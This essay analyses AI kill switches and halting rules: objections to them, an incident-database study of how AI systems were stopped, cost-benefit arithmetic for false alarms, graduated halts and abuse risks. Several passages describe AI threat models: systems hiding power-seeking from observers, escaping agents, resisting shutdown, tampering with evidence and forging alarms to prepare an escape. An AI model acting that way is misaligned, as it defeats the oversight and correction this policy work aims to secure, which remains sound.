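A duty to keep an isolation plan would face two objections that critics raise against halting rules in general. Some critics think the rules are too weak because they would work on today's models but fail against a superintelligent one. Others think nobody can write the rules precisely enough to avoid stopping useful systems. Satisfying both groups is hard because a rule broad enough to catch every dangerous system would also stop more harmless ones.

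### Too weak for superintelligence

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on servers that the company or its partners controlled. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists distributed systems, human dependence and the difficulty of detection as reasons an off-switch may not be enough for more advanced AI. Such a system might run in many places at once, and hospitals or power grids might be unable to do without it.

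Dangerous behavior may also become harder to detect as the stakes rise. Perez cites an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that a more capable system can better predict which attempts to gain power people would notice, and may make only those it expects them to miss. A year without alarming incidents could then mean that the danger had become harder to see.

A working off switch may still go unused. Vermeer, the RAND scientist, told Hall that shutting down a system disrupts operations and puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. A company that halts its model loses customers to rivals that keep theirs running, and if the halt prevents a disaster, the company may never be able to prove it. Barnett and colleagues think governments may not be worried enough to consider halting dangerous AI until there is an emergency.

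Some lawmakers would rather stop anyone from building superintelligence. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would ban it permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A major advantage of a ban is that it doesn't rely on being able to shut down a system that already exists. But the new department would still need evidence that a company had broken the ban, and the power to halt that company. A ban on superintelligence would do little about weaker systems, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

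### Too costly to specify

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, consider it "dangerously unclear" who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act illustrates the last problem. Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, summarised its loss-of-control trigger as a risky action that the developer did not intend. That description could cover many ordinary software faults. Anthropic's draft bill is too narrow and would miss most early warnings.

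Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that it was "reductive" to boil such a complex web of technologies down to a single switch. A law that did so might also remain in force for decades after engineers stopped building the kind of system it described.

A badly specified halt can be expensive, as American regulators found after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. The Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. According to Perez, a court blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" because the department had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued a second order with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A regulator that halted every large AI model because one had misbehaved would invite the same criticism.

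An AI law could leave open the conditions for restarting a halted system and specify only who must write them and by when. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left them open when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of the aircraft's second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. The order set no date for the aircraft's return. The FAA specified the necessary repairs 20 months later, once engineers understood the fault, and each aircraft had to undergo them before it flew again. This precedent applies only partly to AI, because engineers could trace the 737 MAX's fault to a particular piece of software and the systems around it, whereas a developer may be unable to explain why its model misbehaved.

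Legislators have also written at least one fairly precise trigger. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to report when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Perez points out that neither law specifies what the officials who receive the report should do with it. But a halting rule could borrow the definition, so the lack of a usable trigger is a weaker excuse for not writing such a rule than it was in 2024.

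### The record of 1,213 incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to test how stopping AI systems works in practice. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents, and Perez developed the rules for classifying them on 80. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then separately read a summary and up to eight reports for each of the other 1,400. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether anything could have stopped it.

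Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. When the models' answers differed, Perez either decided the case personally or applied preset rules that mostly favoured the answer less helpful to the study's thesis.

In 972 of the incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was under way. Perez does not count a later withdrawal as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and carried on with its patrol. The incident is among the 80% even though the mall took its robots out of service within days. The figure therefore shows how often harm went uninterrupted, but is a poor guide to how many harmful systems are still running.

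Companies, agencies, courts and infrastructure providers carried out 209 of the 241 stops that occurred. The other 32 came from technical cut-offs built into the system. This supports Perez's argument that a halt depends mostly on institutions, at least for the systems of the past two decades.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had a means of stopping the system and did not use it. That is good evidence for Vermeer's worry about incentives, although some of these people may not have noticed the harm. In the other 632, no means of stopping the system was in place, though one was possible. Perez found that 506 of these lacked a legal authority to require the stop and 126 lacked the technology. The balance depends heavily on how independently the system acted.

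| Kind of system | Lacked legal authority | Lacked technology |
|---|---|---|
| Produces an output or a simple reaction | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 506 | 126 |

COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, shows a typical legal gap. Courts could have stopped consulting it on any day, but nobody was responsible for reviewing and suspending it, even after journalists documented its racial bias. Agentic systems can do damage in seconds, so the larger gap is technical. A self-driving car that fails to see a lorry needs equipment that detects the hazard and brakes at once, because no official could issue an order in time. A law that only gave someone the authority to halt an agent would often leave them without the means to do so. Perez therefore also wants a duty to build and maintain those means.

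The evidence about agents is thin, though. Of the 30 agentic cases that lacked technology, 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Only six involved software agents, which are much closer to the systems in this debate. The data also end before OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, and include only two cases of a system resisting a stop.

The count of 506 legal gaps also depends on a coding rule. Perez treated deepfakes and similar content on online platforms as a legal gap, on the grounds that the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. If a reader counted all 331 as technical gaps instead, because no filter can reliably catch such content in advance, the legal share would fall from 80% to 28%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the reversal for agentic systems is less secure than it looks.

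Two other limits affect the whole study. A database of harms seldom includes cases where a company quietly stopped a system before it did harm, so the true share of stops is probably higher than 20%. The two models also agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which they had agreed and found that five needed correcting.

### The cost of a false alarm

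Whether a trigger is too broad depends on how often it would stop a harmless system and how much that would cost. Suppose a halt costs *C* whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss of *L* if it is. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, the halt prevents an average loss of *pL*. It is therefore worth ordering when

*p* > *C* / *L*

All the figures that follow are illustrative. A one-day halt costs $50 million, and each day brings a 1 in 10,000 chance of real danger. A detector raises the alarm on 99% of dangerous days and on 1% of safe ones. When it does, the probability of real danger is

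(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.01, or 1%

The detector is very accurate, but safe days are so common that they produce nearly all the alarms. It would raise almost four false alarms a year, while a real danger would occur about once every 27 years. On a day without an alarm, the chance of danger would be about one in a million.

| Loss if the danger is real | Halt if the probability exceeds | After an alarm | On a quiet day |
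|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5% | Keep running and investigate | Keep running |
| $10 billion | 0.5% | Halt | Keep running |
| $100 trillion | 0.00005% | Halt | Halt |

The break-even loss is about $5 billion. Above that, halting on every alarm is worthwhile, even though about 99 in 100 halts will be unnecessary. The last row is in effect an argument for a ban, because it implies that the system should be off even on days without an alarm. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone will set *L* even higher.

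The calculation's weak point is the daily chance of danger, which nobody can measure for a system that does not yet exist. If it were 1 in 10 million, the chance of danger after an alarm would be only about 0.001%, and the break-even loss would rise to about $5 trillion. People who disagree about halting rules may therefore agree on the arithmetic but start from different estimates of the risk.

The calculation also assumes that the halt works. If it prevents the loss only a fraction *e* of the time, the threshold becomes

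*C* / (*eL*)

If a halt has a one in ten chance of success, the break-even loss rises from $5 billion to $50 billion. The two objections therefore reinforce each other, because a halt that seldom works is harder to justify. This is a good reason to act early, while a halt is still likely to succeed.

### Smaller and shorter halts

False alarms can be made tolerable by starting with a response that costs less than a full shutdown. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes three levels of response: throttling a system, suspending it and shutting it down. In the example, a one-hour pause might cost $2 million. If the pause held off the danger while engineers checked the alarm, it would be worth ordering whenever the potential loss exceeded about $200 million.

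*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) applies the same idea to who may order a halt. Any member of staff worried about an imminent and extreme risk could trigger a first halt, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. This works well because the least disruptive halts need the least evidence. Before training resumed, the technical team would have to present the board with an evidence-based argument that it was safe. The weakness is that the board may be as eager to restart as everyone else, so an outside authority should approve the restart after a serious incident.

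Modern British trains have a similar arrangement. Pulling the passenger alarm at a platform applies the brakes, but between stations it alerts the driver, who can carry on to a safer place to stop. Perez reports that one operator recorded 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Letting the driver decide where to stop reduces the harm from such misuse.

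Checking an alarm before halting can also go wrong. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response, and climbed out onto the track. An AI company that checks alarms first should tell whoever raised the alarm what is happening and how soon it will decide whether to halt.

Gradual measures are least useful against a system that is trying to escape, because throttling alerts it that people are suspicious. When an alarm suggests an escape attempt, cutting the network connection should come first, even if this is more disruptive than slowing the system down.

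### Practice and backups

In *Mandatory kill switch for AI*, Wallis (2026) argues that people have to see an off-switch work before they trust it. Rehearsing a halt helps with both objections. Rehearsals can reveal a switch that would fail, and they show hospitals and banks what they would lose in a halt while they can still prepare. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies would have "no prayer" of making a kill switch work.

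Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, such as treating the most urgent patients, authorising payments or supplying water. If this cut the cost of a halt from $50 million to $10 million, the break-even loss would fall from about $5 billion to $1 billion. But backups cost money every year, and a manual service will deteriorate if nobody uses it. For essential services, backups are probably still worth the money, since they would also help in an ordinary computer failure.

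### Evidence from outside the company

A second check could remove most false alarms. Suppose it confirms 90% of real dangers and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. If a halt requires both checks to indicate danger, the probability that the danger is real rises from 1% to about 15%, and false halts fall from almost four a year to one every five or six years. However, the second check delays the halt, and the two checks together catch only 89% of real dangers. A short pause on the first alarm, followed by a longer halt if the second check confirms it, would reduce the harm from the delay.

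The improvement depends on the checks making different mistakes, but in the five cases Perez corrected, two models from rival companies had given the same wrong answer. Anthropic acknowledges in its own safety policy that AI might eventually do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments and be able to obscure the evidence. It calls for "very high evidentiary standards", which Perez considers a poor defence against a system that can tamper with the evidence. Records the system cannot reach, such as a bank's payment history or an internet carrier's traffic logs, would be more reliable.

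Perez suggests three ways to bring in such evidence under the EU's AI Act. Businesses that use an AI system would see how its developer had tested it. They would report serious incidents to the regulator and the developer at the same time, instead of telling the developer first as the Act now requires. If they gave the regulator credible evidence, it would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. This would weaken the developer's control over a trigger that it judges itself. But regulators would need enough staff to read the reports, and the EU's small AI Office may not have them.

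### Who pays for a mistake

A company weighs a halt differently from society because it pays for the halt but not for all the harm. Suppose a disaster would cause $10 billion of damage, and the company would go bankrupt after paying $1 billion. A $50 million halt is worthwhile to the company only if the probability of disaster exceeds 5%, but society would want it to halt at 0.5%. The company would therefore ignore an alarm that indicated a 1% probability of disaster.

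Compensation could close the gap. If a public or industry fund repaid 90% of the cost of a halt, the company would lose $5 million and its threshold would also fall to 0.5%. But a fund that paid for every halt would reward companies for carelessly building systems that set off alarms. It should pay only when the company reported promptly and had kept to its safety plan. Requiring companies to insure against the full $10 billion would have a similar effect without public money, if any insurer would sell such a policy.

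Officials also have distorted incentives, because everyone can see the cost of an unnecessary halt but no one sees the disaster that a halt prevented. An official who correctly followed the $10 billion row of the table would appear wrong 99 times in 100, and would probably soon stop ordering halts. Reviewers should therefore judge whether a decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. They should examine refusals to halt just as carefully, or officials will learn that doing nothing is safer for them.

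Court review also has limits. The drilling companies won in court but then faced a second moratorium, because the ruling covered only the first order. An AI law could prevent this by requiring new evidence before an authority repeats an order that a court has overturned.

### How governments and attackers could abuse a halt

In *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, Charles (2026) objects that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". This overstates the power the Act grants, since it requires a defined incident and a proportionate response, but the fear of abuse is reasonable. A government could halt a model that helps journalists investigate the government, or threaten a halt to make a company change what its model tells users about an election.

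Leaving halting powers out of the law would not remove this danger, because the government's order over Fable 5 did not rely on them. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal authority for that order was plausible but the facts were unclear. A dedicated law could make abuse harder if it adopted the limits that Perez proposes, such as stated reasons and expiry dates, and stopped officials from using export controls to get around those limits. It should also restrict the grounds for a halt to what a system does, such as breaking into computers, and exclude political opinions in its output.

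American law gives some regulators more power than others to act without a court. A workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the site, and the Labor Secretary has to ask a court to do so. The Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator issue its own order for up to 60 days when going to court first is impracticable. The Clean Air Act's approach fits a fast-moving AI emergency better, but 60 days is far too long to halt a service that millions of people use.

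Attackers may be a greater danger than officials. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) could prove right if every hospital and power company relied on one model and a hostile state learned how to switch it off. Attackers have already used the Triton malware to target a safety shutdown system. Perez would require proof of who sent a stop command and of their authority to send it.

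Attackers could also do harm without touching the switch, by forging evidence of danger. In the example, adding ten fake alarms a year would lower the chance that any given alarm was real from 1% to about 0.3% and raise the break-even loss from $5 billion to $19 billion. Responders who kept finding nothing would start to ignore the alarms. A system planning to escape could also forge alarms for this purpose, so investigators should treat a sudden run of false alarms as a possible attack.

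The best protection against theft of a halt switch's key is to limit how much each switch can stop. Machinery standards already give each emergency button a defined span of control, and AI services could have separate switches for separate customers and sites. A thief with one key could then shut down only one hospital's system. However, a halting authority would have to send many authenticated orders to stop everything, which would take longer unless it had prepared them in advance.
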